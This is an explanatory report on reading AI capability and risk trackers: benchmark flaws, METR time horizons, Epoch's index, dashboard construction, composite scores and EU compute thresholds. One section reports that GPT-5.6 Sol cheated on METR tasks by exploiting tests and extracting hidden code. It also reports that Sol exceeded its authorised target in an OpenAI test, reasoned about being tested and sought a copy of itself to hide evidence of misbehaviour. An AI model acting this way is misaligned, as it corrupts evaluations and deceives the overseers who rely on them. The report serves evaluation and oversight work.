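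A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 with faulty tests would score about 84%. Higher scores could come from solutions that happened to pass the faulty tests, or from memory, since OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because faulty tests lower scores while memorised answers raise them, the net error is hard to estimate. SWE-bench Verified is still one of the 59 benchmarks in Epoch's index.

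### What a time horizon means

METR's measure isn't capped at 100%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and records how consistently it completes each one. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and the 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

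eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure continuous running time, though people often take it to mean that the model can work unaided for that long. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The model might finish a task of that length in 20 minutes, or run for six hours and fail.

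A 50% success rate is also too low for much practical work. If a project consists of four tasks at the model's horizon, each depending on the one before, the model has about a 6% chance of completing all four without help. The horizon is measured mostly on software tasks, so it can't be used to predict the length of legal or laboratory tasks a model could handle.

Time-horizon estimates are very uncertain even in ordinary cases. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 75 to 350 minutes, with the top nearly five times the bottom. A 20% difference between two models' horizons is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

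### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

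METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three rules have drawbacks. Counting every attempt as a failure could understate Sol's ability, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

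METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. In May 2026 it had already warned that its current tasks don't give reliable estimates above 16 hours, and the interval around even the 11.3-hour estimate extends well past that limit. The choice of rule also changes Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer, but under either of the other rules it would have a far longer horizon than Opus 4.6.

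A dashboard with room for only one figure should probably use 11.3 hours, because METR calculated it by the same rule as its figures for other models. It should also give the interval and mention the cheating. METR believes that the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts affect the amount of cheating.

To judge how dangerous Sol was, METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and METR's own main test contributed little.

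### Joining many tests on one scale

Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually saturates within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining old and new tests on one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch produced with researchers from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind, whose models the index compares with those of other companies, also helped fund the work.

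Models that take more than one test link those tests together. Suppose model X scores 60% on an easy test and model Y scores 90%. On a hard test, Y scores 20% and model Z scores 60%. X and Z have no test in common, but Y's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so all three models can be placed on one scale.

Epoch AI does this for hundreds of models with a formula from educational testing, where students often sit different exams:

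expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability is the model's ECI, and difficulty is the ECI at which a model should score 50%. The slope is how quickly scores rise around that point. Two tests in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

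The formula also shows why a saturated test is little help in comparing strong models. On ARC-AGI, a model with an ECI of 165 should score 98.4% and one with an ECI of 175 should score 99.8%. Ordinary noise could easily hide that difference of 1.4 percentage points.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable. Differences between scores are more meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. But METR's horizons are now among the 59 tests in the index, so a dashboard that shows both series is partly showing the same evidence twice.

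Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 tests itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests, it relies on scores that developers reported. It acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, or train their models to do well on particular tests. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of this. The real gap between those models and the leading closed ones could therefore be wider than the index shows.

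Epoch also uses each model's best score on a test across different settings, such as reasoning effort. This suits risk assessors, who need to know the most a model can do, but it overstates what a typical user gets. It also favours models that testers have tried in more settings.

### Why old scores move

Epoch AI calculates all ECI values together, so a new result for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a test and, through that, the scores of other models. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, had an ECI of 153.99 in one edition of Epoch AI's data and 153.06 in a later one. Leading models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so the change equals less than a month of progress. It matters little for a long trend but could reverse the order of two models with similar scores. To compare models, an analyst should take all the values from the same edition.

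In November 2026, Epoch AI made a larger change by replacing the statistical method. The old method chose the values that minimized the squared error between predicted and observed scores. The new one is Bayesian and estimates a distribution of plausible values for each model and test. The published ECI is now the mean of a model's distribution, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

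The Bayesian method also estimates noise separately for each test, so a test on which models' scores vary a lot for no clear reason has less influence on the results. Epoch wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and a way to compare models directly. Each simulated set of plausible values includes every model, so an analyst can count how often one model scores higher than another. If it leads in 950 of 1,000 sets, it has a 95% chance of being the more capable on this measure, even if the two published intervals overlap.

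Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch fixes their values to define the scale, not because it knows their capability exactly. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to these two.

The rule for including a model is also stricter. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FAQ* required at least four benchmark scores. The current method requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. A new model that scores close to 100% on most tests could therefore be left off the chart because its scores are too high.

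Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index can show whether a model is better at hacking tasks than its general score would suggest. Most readers of a risk dashboard would want to know whether hacking ability is growing faster than other abilities, but a chart of the index can't show this. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that all three indexes are scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

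Companies can also build their own versions. Anthropic's includes internal tests, and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

### From capability to risk

A model with a high score may still be unable to do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI. The test covered only one organisation's work, judged by its own standard, but it is a reason not to treat an index value as a measure of what work AI could replace.

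A risk estimate needs more than evidence of capability. It also has to cover who can use the model, what safeguards they face, what they intend and how they deploy it. In this invented example, Model A succeeds at a harmful task twice as often as Model B, but its developer offers it only to selected organisations and blocks most misuse:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 500 | 1,000,000 |
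| Share who attempt the harmful task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of attempts that get past safeguards | 10% | 100% |
| Success rate when nothing blocks the attempt | 90% | 45% |
| Expected successes | 0.0045 | 45 |

Model B causes 10,000 times as many successful misuses, although a capability chart would rank it lower. The calculation leaves out severity, and one successful misuse of a more capable model could do much more damage. It also assumes that the same share of each model's users has bad intentions, which is doubtful if Model A's developer vets its customers. Benchmark scores include none of these other inputs.

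Access and safeguards can change without any change in the model. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations and planned to open it to ordinary subscribers within days. A wider release like this increases the number of people who could misuse a model but doesn't affect its capability scores. Testers may also examine a version that the public can't use. METR, for example, had access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one, so readers need to know which version a result describes.

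Deployment matters because a model can cause harm that no user intended. An agent with access to company accounts can do more damage than the same model in a chat window, and monitoring may catch a mistake before it spreads. When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step beyond earlier models, it considered the model's time horizon and whether any changes to its design, training incentives, tools or access affected risk.

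Capability scores also don't measure how a model tends to behave. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A capability index would show Astra's gains in capability but not this improvement in behaviour.

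The 0% is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test. In its report on Sol, METR had warned that much less visible misbehaviour in a future model could be a bad sign, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR had seen Sol reason about being tested, and OpenAI had told METR of cases where Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model had become safer or only better at hiding what it does.

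## Combining sources into one dashboard or score

A capability score, an incident count or a safety grade covers only part of the risk from AI, so many dashboards show several of them together, and some combine them into a single score. The builder has to choose the sources and decide how often to refresh them, then match names and dates across datasets and deal with missing values. A single score also needs weights. Early mistakes are hard to correct. For example, no choice of weights will help if two columns contain the same data.

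### Tracing figures to their origin

Many charts of AI incidents use data from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative takes the 1,600 incidents in its tracker from the database and adds its own labels. Stanford's AI Index republishes the database's yearly counts, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* takes them from the AI Index. The MIT initiative says the 2026 World Disasters Report and TIME have used its labelled version.

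A reader who sees incidents rising in all of these has seen the same evidence several times. If the database's editors miss an event, it will be missing from the others too. MIT's labels add information about the type and severity of harm, but not about how many incidents happened.

The OECD's monitor is a better check because its software collects news articles itself, but a burst of press interest can still raise both counts. Trackers that depend on the same newspapers also tend to find the same events, so using the overlap between their lists to estimate how many incidents both have missed will give too low a figure. If two independent searches each find 100 incidents and 50 appear in both, each has caught about half, which suggests a total of about 200. Shared sources increase the overlap and so lower the estimated total. Kumar and colleagues, whose registry of agent incidents drew partly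 on existing databases, warn that duplicates can't show how many events went undisclosed.

GLOBAÏA's observatory has a longer list of sources. The table traces the main capability and incident sources that GLOBAÏA named on 1 December 2026, and its estimates of training cost.

| Source | Where the data come from | Overlap with the rest of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | Epoch's tests, outside leaderboards and some developers' own results | Includes METR's time horizons |
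| METR's time horizon | METR's tests | Feeds Epoch's index |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Anthropic's ratings of its own work | Same company as the next row |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews | Uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's index |
| Epoch's compute and cost estimates | Company disclosures and Epoch's inferences | Often share the same hardware details |
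| Stanford's AI Index | A compilation of other trackers | Takes incident counts from the AI Incident Database |
| AI Incident Database | Public reports that people submit | Feeds the AI Index |
| OECD's monitor | News articles | Uses much of the same press coverage |
| AIAAIC | Public sources that curators select | Uses much of the same press coverage |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks described in research | Little, but MIT's separate incident tracker uses the AI Incident Database |

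The list contains much less independent evidence than its length suggests. If Epoch overestimates how long a model's chips ran, for example, the model will appear too high on both the compute and cost charts.

Sources can also count different things. In an October 2026 copy of the observatory, GLOBAÏA described the public record of incidents as over 14,000 entries at the OECD, over 5,000 in the AI Incident Database and over 1,700 in MIT's repository. The OECD's total includes hazards that have harmed nobody. The AI Incident Database's figure probably counts reports rather than incidents, and MIT's probably counts risks taken from the academic literature. The sum of the three numbers would have no clear meaning.

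### Refreshing the figures

Republished data can be more than a year old. A copy of Our World in Data's incident chart archived in March 2026 still ended in 2024. The site had last updated the chart in April 2025 and expected the next update in May 2026, after the new AI Index. Our World in Data gives these dates, but someone who copied only the chart could easily present 2024 as the latest year.

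Refreshing a dashboard more often doesn't always help, because data for recent months is usually incomplete. The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of reporting lag, the time between an incident and the first report of it. A builder can use this chart to decide how many recent months to shade as provisional.

The text around a chart also needs updating. GLOBAÏA's October copy listed the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark as about 25%, although OpenAI had advertised 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier the month before. The same copy gave the number of incidents displayed as 139 in one place and 147 in another. It also described training compute as growing fivefold a year and as doubling every nine months. Over six years, compute would grow about 15,600-fold at the first rate but only 256-fold at the second. Other researchers found a nine-month doubling time for the performance of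 AI supercomputers, so someone may have attached the wrong figure to the chart.

### A count that seemed to jump

*Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), a Tech Jacks Solutions brief for people who follow AI regulation, reported a sudden rise in the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 on 20 April to more than 30 on 2 May. It attributed both figures to Epoch AI. The EU AI Act presumes that models above this compute threshold pose systemic risk.

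Epoch AI had already identified over 30 such models by June 2025, so the higher count was not new. It had seen about two new ones announced per month during 2024, and at that rate 18 more models would have taken nine months to appear rather than 12 days.

A companion article, *The 44x Problem* (2026), suggested that the jump came from new releases, revised estimates or both, but did not consider that the two numbers might come from different counts. The site's later posts make that explanation more likely. *EU AI Act August 2 Deadline* (2026) gave 12 models on 5 May, *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30, and *EU AI Act Annex III Delay Confirmed* (2026) gave 12 again on 15 May.

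It is unclear where the 12 came from. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions had described them as "notable" models in Epoch's database, so someone may have applied a filter. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 9 have a "high-precision" compute estimate, 14 have a "low-precision" one and 10 are "speculative". Depending on the filter, an analyst could report 9, 23 or 33 models from the same page, before counting the 22 borderline ones.

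The brief also reported that training compute for the median frontier model had grown about 44 times a year since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Its older estimate for notable models since 2010 was 4.4 times a year, so the brief may have dropped a decimal point. A quick calculation would have exposed the problem, because 44 times a year compounds to about 85,000 times over three years. Even if the median model had started with a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, the median three years later would be 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 36 times the largest known training run.

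Tech Jacks Solutions disclosed that it had no working link to the source and labelled the evidence weak, but the headline gave both figures without that warning. A dashboard builder should find the original page and the date of the count before importing a number like this.

### Matching names and dates

Datasets often use different names for the same company. A program that searches for "xAI" in a table listing "SpaceXAI" will find no chips, and a carelessly built dashboard may show the missing figure as zero. The usual fix is a table of aliases with the dates on which each name applied. The table should also record whether "Google" means Google DeepMind or the whole company.

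Events are harder to match because they have no official names. Kumar and colleagues looked for exact identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the same vendor and date, or similar titles. A person then checked every proposed match. Without the merges, the registry would have been 24% larger. The researchers also recorded each merge so that others can check or reverse it.

The builder also has to choose either the date of the harm or the date of the news, because mixing the two can make the same event appear twice.

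Matching by category avoids matching individual events, but it loses detail. Michaels and colleagues acknowledge that MIT's Risk Navigator gives each incident only one risk domain even if it fits several, and that its laws come disproportionately from the US. A domain with many laws and few incidents might be well regulated, or its incidents might be filed under another domain. For this reason, the Navigator shows the datasets side by side instead of combining them into a score.

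### Dealing with missing values

How to fill a gap in the data depends on why it exists. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes gaps that arise by chance, gaps that other data can explain, and gaps that depend on the missing value itself. For example, rich households may be less likely to report their income. No statistical test can identify this last kind, and most methods for filling gaps assume that there are none.

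Training compute probably has this problem, because the developers of the largest models disclose the least. Dropping incomplete rows would remove many of those models. The handbook cites a rule of thumb against dropping rows when more than 5% of values are missing, and Epoch has no compute figure for 62% of the models it tracks. Filling the gaps with an average would understate the compute of the largest models.

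A more careful method is multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills each gap with several plausible values and repeats the calculation with each. The spread of results shows how much the gaps matter. But if all the plausible values come from models whose developers disclose their compute, the results can agree closely and still be wrong.

A blank in safety data can mean that the company did not run the test, that it ran the test but kept the result private, or that the test does not apply to its product. These cases need separate codes, because a grader might reasonably penalise the first two but not the last. Kumar and colleagues recorded unknowns explicitly and left financial losses out of their main analysis because too few records included them.

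### Scaling, weighting and adding

Incident counts and benchmark percentages have different units, so a builder has to convert them to a common scale before adding them. One common method gives the best performer 100, the worst 0, and the rest proportional scores in between. If three developers have 2, 4 and 10 incidents, their scores are 100, 75 and 0. If a fourth developer with 50 incidents joins, the score of the developer with 10 rises from 0 to 83, though its record hasn't improved. The OECD handbook warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks in this way. Ranking the developers avoids the problem but hides the size of the gaps between them.

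In the following invented example, two developers have scores out of 100, and a higher incident score means a better record.

| | Disclosure | Incident record | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| Developer B | 50 | 90 | 60 |

With equal weights, the two tie. Other reasonable methods put one or the other ahead:

| Method | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66.7 | 66.7 | Tie |
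| Double weight on disclosure | 72.5 | 62.5 | A |
| Double weight on incidents | 60.0 | 72.5 | B |
| Double weight on evaluations | 67.5 | 65.0 | A |
| Equal weights, B's evaluation score missing and left out | 66.7 | 70.0 | B |
| Equal weights, B's evaluation score missing and counted as zero | 66.7 | 46.7 | A |

A builder can test how much the weights matter by trying every combination. In this example, A leads in about 54% of possible weightings and B in 46%, so the data alone don't determine which should rank higher. Equal weights are also a judgment, because they assume that a point of disclosure is worth as much as a point on the incident record.

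Leaving out missing scores also rewards developers for withholding low ones. B gains 3.3 points by withholding its evaluation score of 60, because that score is below the average of its other two. Counting a missing score as zero removes this incentive but can penalize a developer when a test doesn't apply to it. It would be more honest to report B's total as a range from 46.7 to 80, depending on the missing score. B would beat A if that score were above 60.

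In a simple average, high scores can offset a low one, however low it is. A developer with 100 for disclosure, 0 for its incident record and 100 for evaluations would score 66.7, the same as A and B. The handbook describes geometric averaging as one way to limit this. For three equally weighted scores, the builder multiplies them and takes the cube root. That gives A 63.2, B 64.6 and the third developer zero. B now ranks above A because its scores are more even.

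The choice of indicators can also introduce hidden weights. Suppose a builder averages incident scores from the AI Incident Database, MIT's tracker, the AI Index and the OECD, giving each a weight of 25%. Three of the four use data from the AI Incident Database, so it determines 75% of the result. Grouping indicators also changes their weights. The AI Safety Index makes each of its six domains one-sixth of the score, but if it weighted all 37 indicators equally, Information Sharing would count for 27% and Existential Safety for 11%.

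A high correlation between two indicators can be a sign of double counting, but it isn't proof. The handbook gives the example of two European indicators, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88. They might measure the same thing or two stages in adopting technology, and a builder has to decide which by considering what the indicators mean.

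### Whether to publish a composite

Supporters of composite scores argue that a single figure attracts journalists and, through them, policymakers. A headline has room to report that no company scored above a C+, but not to list 37 separate indicators. A score can also show change over time if its indicators and weights stay the same. However, keeping them the same can make the score less relevant, since the most important risks may change from year to year.

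Critics of composite scores prefer a good set of separate indicators because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary. A composite can also hide a serious failing, and it tends to neglect whatever is hard to measure. The OECD handbook leaves the dispute open, treating composites as a way to start a discussion and judging each one by whether it suits its purpose.

Some composites have a better basis for their weights. Gross domestic product combines very different goods by weighting them at market prices. In Epoch's Capabilities Index, AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a statistical model can estimate how much each test reveals about a shared ability. Disclosure and incident records may not move together in this way. If they don't, the builder has to choose the weights by judgment.

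The case for ranking developers by a single safety score is currently weak, especially because companies can choose which results to publish. Separate scores for disclosure, incidents and evaluations would take little more space. If a builder publishes a combined score, readers should be able to change the weights and see the separate scores beside it.

### Design choices that reduce error

Uncertainty should be visible in the chart itself. Epoch AI puts a small question mark beside models with "Speculative" estimates, which is better than a footnote but doesn't show how wide the range is. A vertical bar would show the range. For composite scores, the OECD handbook recommends giving uncertainty bounds for both scores and ranks.

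Statistical intervals can still miss the largest source of error. Kumar and colleagues found that 24% of 336 records of generative AI agents taking some action involved actual harm. The 95% interval was 20–29% when they treated each record as independent, and 15–38% when they allowed for similarities between records from the same website. When they removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%, above both intervals. Any dashboard builder can run this test with little effort by repeating a calculation without its largest sources.

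Each figure needs a date, and often more than one. Poleg shows the latest observation and the expected update frequency beside his compute chart, but the date of the model that set the current record would also help. Missing values should be visible too, for example as a break in the line.

A version history lets readers tell a change in the world from a change in method. GLOBAÏA's October copy had a chart of leading models based on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The top score had risen from 5 in early 2023 to 53.4, and the lead had changed 28 times. A chart with the same title in GLOBAÏA's *The Acceleration* uses Epoch's index and shows a rise from 122 to 174, with 12 changes of leader. Scores can also shift when a single index is revised. When Artificial Analysis revised its tests in September 2026, almost every score on GLOBAÏA's chart fell by around six points.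 GLOBAÏA explained this change beside the chart.

The observatory's ratio of spending on AI capability to spending on safety also changed, from 200–1,200 to 1 in October to about 700–1,400 to 1 in December. The October range allowed for counting companies' own safety teams, while GLOBAÏA explained the December range only by what it counted as capability spending, so the change does not necessarily mean that safety spending fell behind. A dated note on the change and a download of the old data would help readers work out the reason.

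Self-reported figures should look different from outside measurements, perhaps with a different marker shape. GLOBAÏA's source list puts Anthropic's measure of its own automation beside METR's test results, and a reader may not know that Anthropic rated itself. This distinction, the dates and the ranges should all be part of the image so that they are kept when someone copies the chart.

All of this can fit in a short label. For the count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the label might be "33 models, Epoch AI estimate, mid-2025; 9 high-precision, 14 low-precision, 10 speculative; 22 more possible."

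## Using a figure in a decision or a study

A good label tells readers how uncertain a figure is, but whether the figure is good enough depends on what they want to do with it. A compute estimate that could be ten times too high may be fine for a chart of 15 years of growth and useless for deciding whether a law covers one model. These steps work for any of the trackers:

1. Write down the question, including the population and the period.
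2. Find the source that first produced the figure.
3. Read that source's definition and compare it with the question.
4. Check how much of the population the source covers and the date of its data.
5. Work out how large an error would change the decision, and compare that margin with the figure's likely error.
6. Act on the figure, look for better evidence or abstain.

For the first step, Mengesha and colleagues give incident questions a standard form, in which the analyst names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count and over what period. A question can be too narrow. For example, a search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help may return few full matches but many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or people who survived. The analyst should then consider widening the question.

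One approach is to use a direct measurement if there is one, then a combination of partial sources, then a range from experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree, abstaining is treated as a valid finding. For compute, a fixed limit like this would rule out every estimate Epoch AI labels "Speculative", since those ranges span a factor of nearly 1,000 from bottom to top. That would be too strict, because even a very rough estimate can settle a question if it is far enough from the threshold.

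### Is a model above the EU's threshold?

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Suppose Epoch AI's database lists a model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An official at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, wants to know whether the model exceeds the threshold.

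The estimate is twice the threshold, so an error of a factor of 2 would change the answer. Even a "Confident" label allows for a factor of 3. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the estimate, the official can calculate:

probability of exceeding the threshold = Φ(1.645 × log(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ log k)

Here k is the label's factor (3, 10 or 31), and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The formula uses 1.645 because a 90% interval extends that many standard deviations to each side. For a "Confident" estimate, the expression in brackets is 1.645 × 0.301 ÷ 0.477, or 1.04, which gives a probability of 0.85. The table also shows the chance that the same model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53.

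| Epoch's label | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ | Chance of exceeding 10²⁶ | Estimate needed for a 95% chance of exceeding 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.85 | 0.01 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 0.69 | 0.13 | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 0.63 | 0.22 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

With a "Speculative" label, the estimate is only a little better than a coin toss for judging whether the model is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A model with the same label listed at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold, would still have a 37% chance of being above it.

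These probabilities are based only on the estimate and its label. The true probability is higher if the official knows that the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the training run, and lower if most similar models fall well short of the threshold.

The developer can answer the question much more precisely. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. If the developer reports 2 × 10²⁵, the true figure should be between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. The developer would be in doubt only if its estimate fell between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵.

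### What each threshold counts

The official also has to check that Epoch and the law are counting the same thing. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Commission's guidelines go into more detail:

| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Epoch's main column |
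|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because Epoch's two guides disagree |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, even for data the developer discards | Not specified | Left open |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No | Not specified | Left open |
| Failed experiments | No | Not specified | No |

In an invented example, a developer uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main run, 1 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning and 4 × 10²⁴ to generate private training data, most of which it throws away. Epoch could correctly record 7 or 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold, while the total under the EU guidelines would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Confidence labels don't cover this kind of gap, because both figures are correct.

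A hardware estimate can also include work that the EU total may leave out, such as calculations that developers sometimes have their chips repeat during training to save memory. Epoch AI records two kinds of utilisation, one that covers everything the chips did and one that covers only the work that contributed to the model. An estimate that uses the first kind will include the repeats.

A small model trained to imitate a much larger one could stay under the EU threshold, because the larger model's training doesn't count. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other criteria. Its guidelines call training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. California's legislature made a related point in SB 53, which states that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future (Emerging Technology Observatory,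 *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)*, 2025).

Thresholds can change, so an official should confirm the current figure before doing the calculation. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure. The Commission had not committed to doing so, although a review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

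### What the estimate can justify

The official should check the AI Office's files before contacting the developer. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, because they plan their computing in advance. In the notification, the developer gives the figure to two significant digits and explains the calculation.

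If there is no notification, an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ is a good reason to send a request for information, whatever its label. If the estimate turns out to be wrong, the request will have taken some staff time on both sides. The reply should also cover the private data generation and fine-tuning that outsiders can't see.

The same estimate can't justify a finding that the developer broke the law by failing to notify. An official who made that accusation based on a "Speculative" estimate would be wrong more than a third of the time. The consequences are also much more serious, because fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

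Even an exact figure may not settle whether a model poses a systemic risk, because a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The developer has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none. The developer's obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument.

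### A sentence for a minister

A minister is to give a speech on AI safety, and an adviser has found the 55% rise in incidents reported by Stanford's AI Index. The first draft reads:

> AI incidents rose by 55% last year, which shows that AI is becoming more dangerous.

The adviser traces the number to the AI Incident Database and writes a second version:

The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of alleged harm and near harm, listed 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. We don't know how much of that rise came from wider use of AI and how much from more reporting.

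The first draft uses a count of database entries to answer a question about danger. Changing "shows" to "may show" wouldn't help much, because the count is consistent with either a rising or a falling rate of harm per use.

The second version also makes clear what the number covers. The database includes entries from around the world, so the minister can't present the rise as a national trend. An entry may describe a near miss, so "AI harmed people 362 times" would also be wrong. Because trackers define incidents differently, a count needs the name of its tracker beside it. It also needs the years, since "last year" will be wrong by January and the total for 2025 may still rise.

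If the minister wants to say something about danger, the adviser can look for a narrower harm with better data. For example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US crash reports per mile driven by self-driving cars fell in 2025. That supports a statement about those cars in the US, but not about AI in general.

The second version would also suit a speech in favour of mandatory reporting, since it makes clear how little the government knows. But a reporting law doesn't automatically produce a national or European total. Mengesha and colleagues point out that under the EU AI Act, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, reports on the most capable general-purpose models go to the AI Office, and nobody has a mandate to combine them. An adviser drafting a new law could include that mandate.

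### Regressing scores on compute

A researcher wants to know how much benchmark scores rise with training compute among language models released since 2023. Most of the compute figures originate in Epoch AI's database, and it matters how Epoch arrived at each one. For some closed models, Epoch estimated training compute from benchmark scores.

With one benchmark and a straight line, the circularity is exact. Suppose that models with known compute fit this line:

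score = a + b × log(compute)

To estimate a closed model's compute, the estimator turns the formula around:

log(compute) = (score − a) ÷ b

When the researcher plots the closed model's score against this estimate, the point falls exactly on the line, whatever the score was.

Suppose the researcher has 50 models with known compute, and compute explains half of the variation in their scores (an R² of 0.5). The researcher then adds 50 closed models whose scores have the same average and spread, but whose compute comes from the formula. R² rises to 0.75, and the standard error of the slope falls by about 60%. The relationship looks much stronger and more certain, although the new points contain no evidence about it.

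Epoch AI's actual method uses many benchmarks and S-shaped curves, and sometimes other information about a developer's resources, so the points would not fit perfectly. The method also hides differences in efficiency between developers. If a developer reached a score with half the compute the curves imply, Epoch's estimate would be twice the true figure.

To remove models whose estimates rely on benchmarks, a researcher should drop every record whose estimation-method field lists benchmarks, even if the field also lists hardware. Dropping all "Speculative" records instead would lose estimates that aren't based on benchmarks, such as the one for GPT-4.

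The remaining sample contains few large closed models, and this can bias the slope. In another invented example, open and closed models both gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but closed models score 10 points higher at any given level:

| | Average score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Average score at 10²⁵ FLOP | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Closed models | 60 | 70 | 10 |
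| Sample with equal numbers of both at 10²⁴ but only open models at 10²⁵ | 55 | 60 | 5 |

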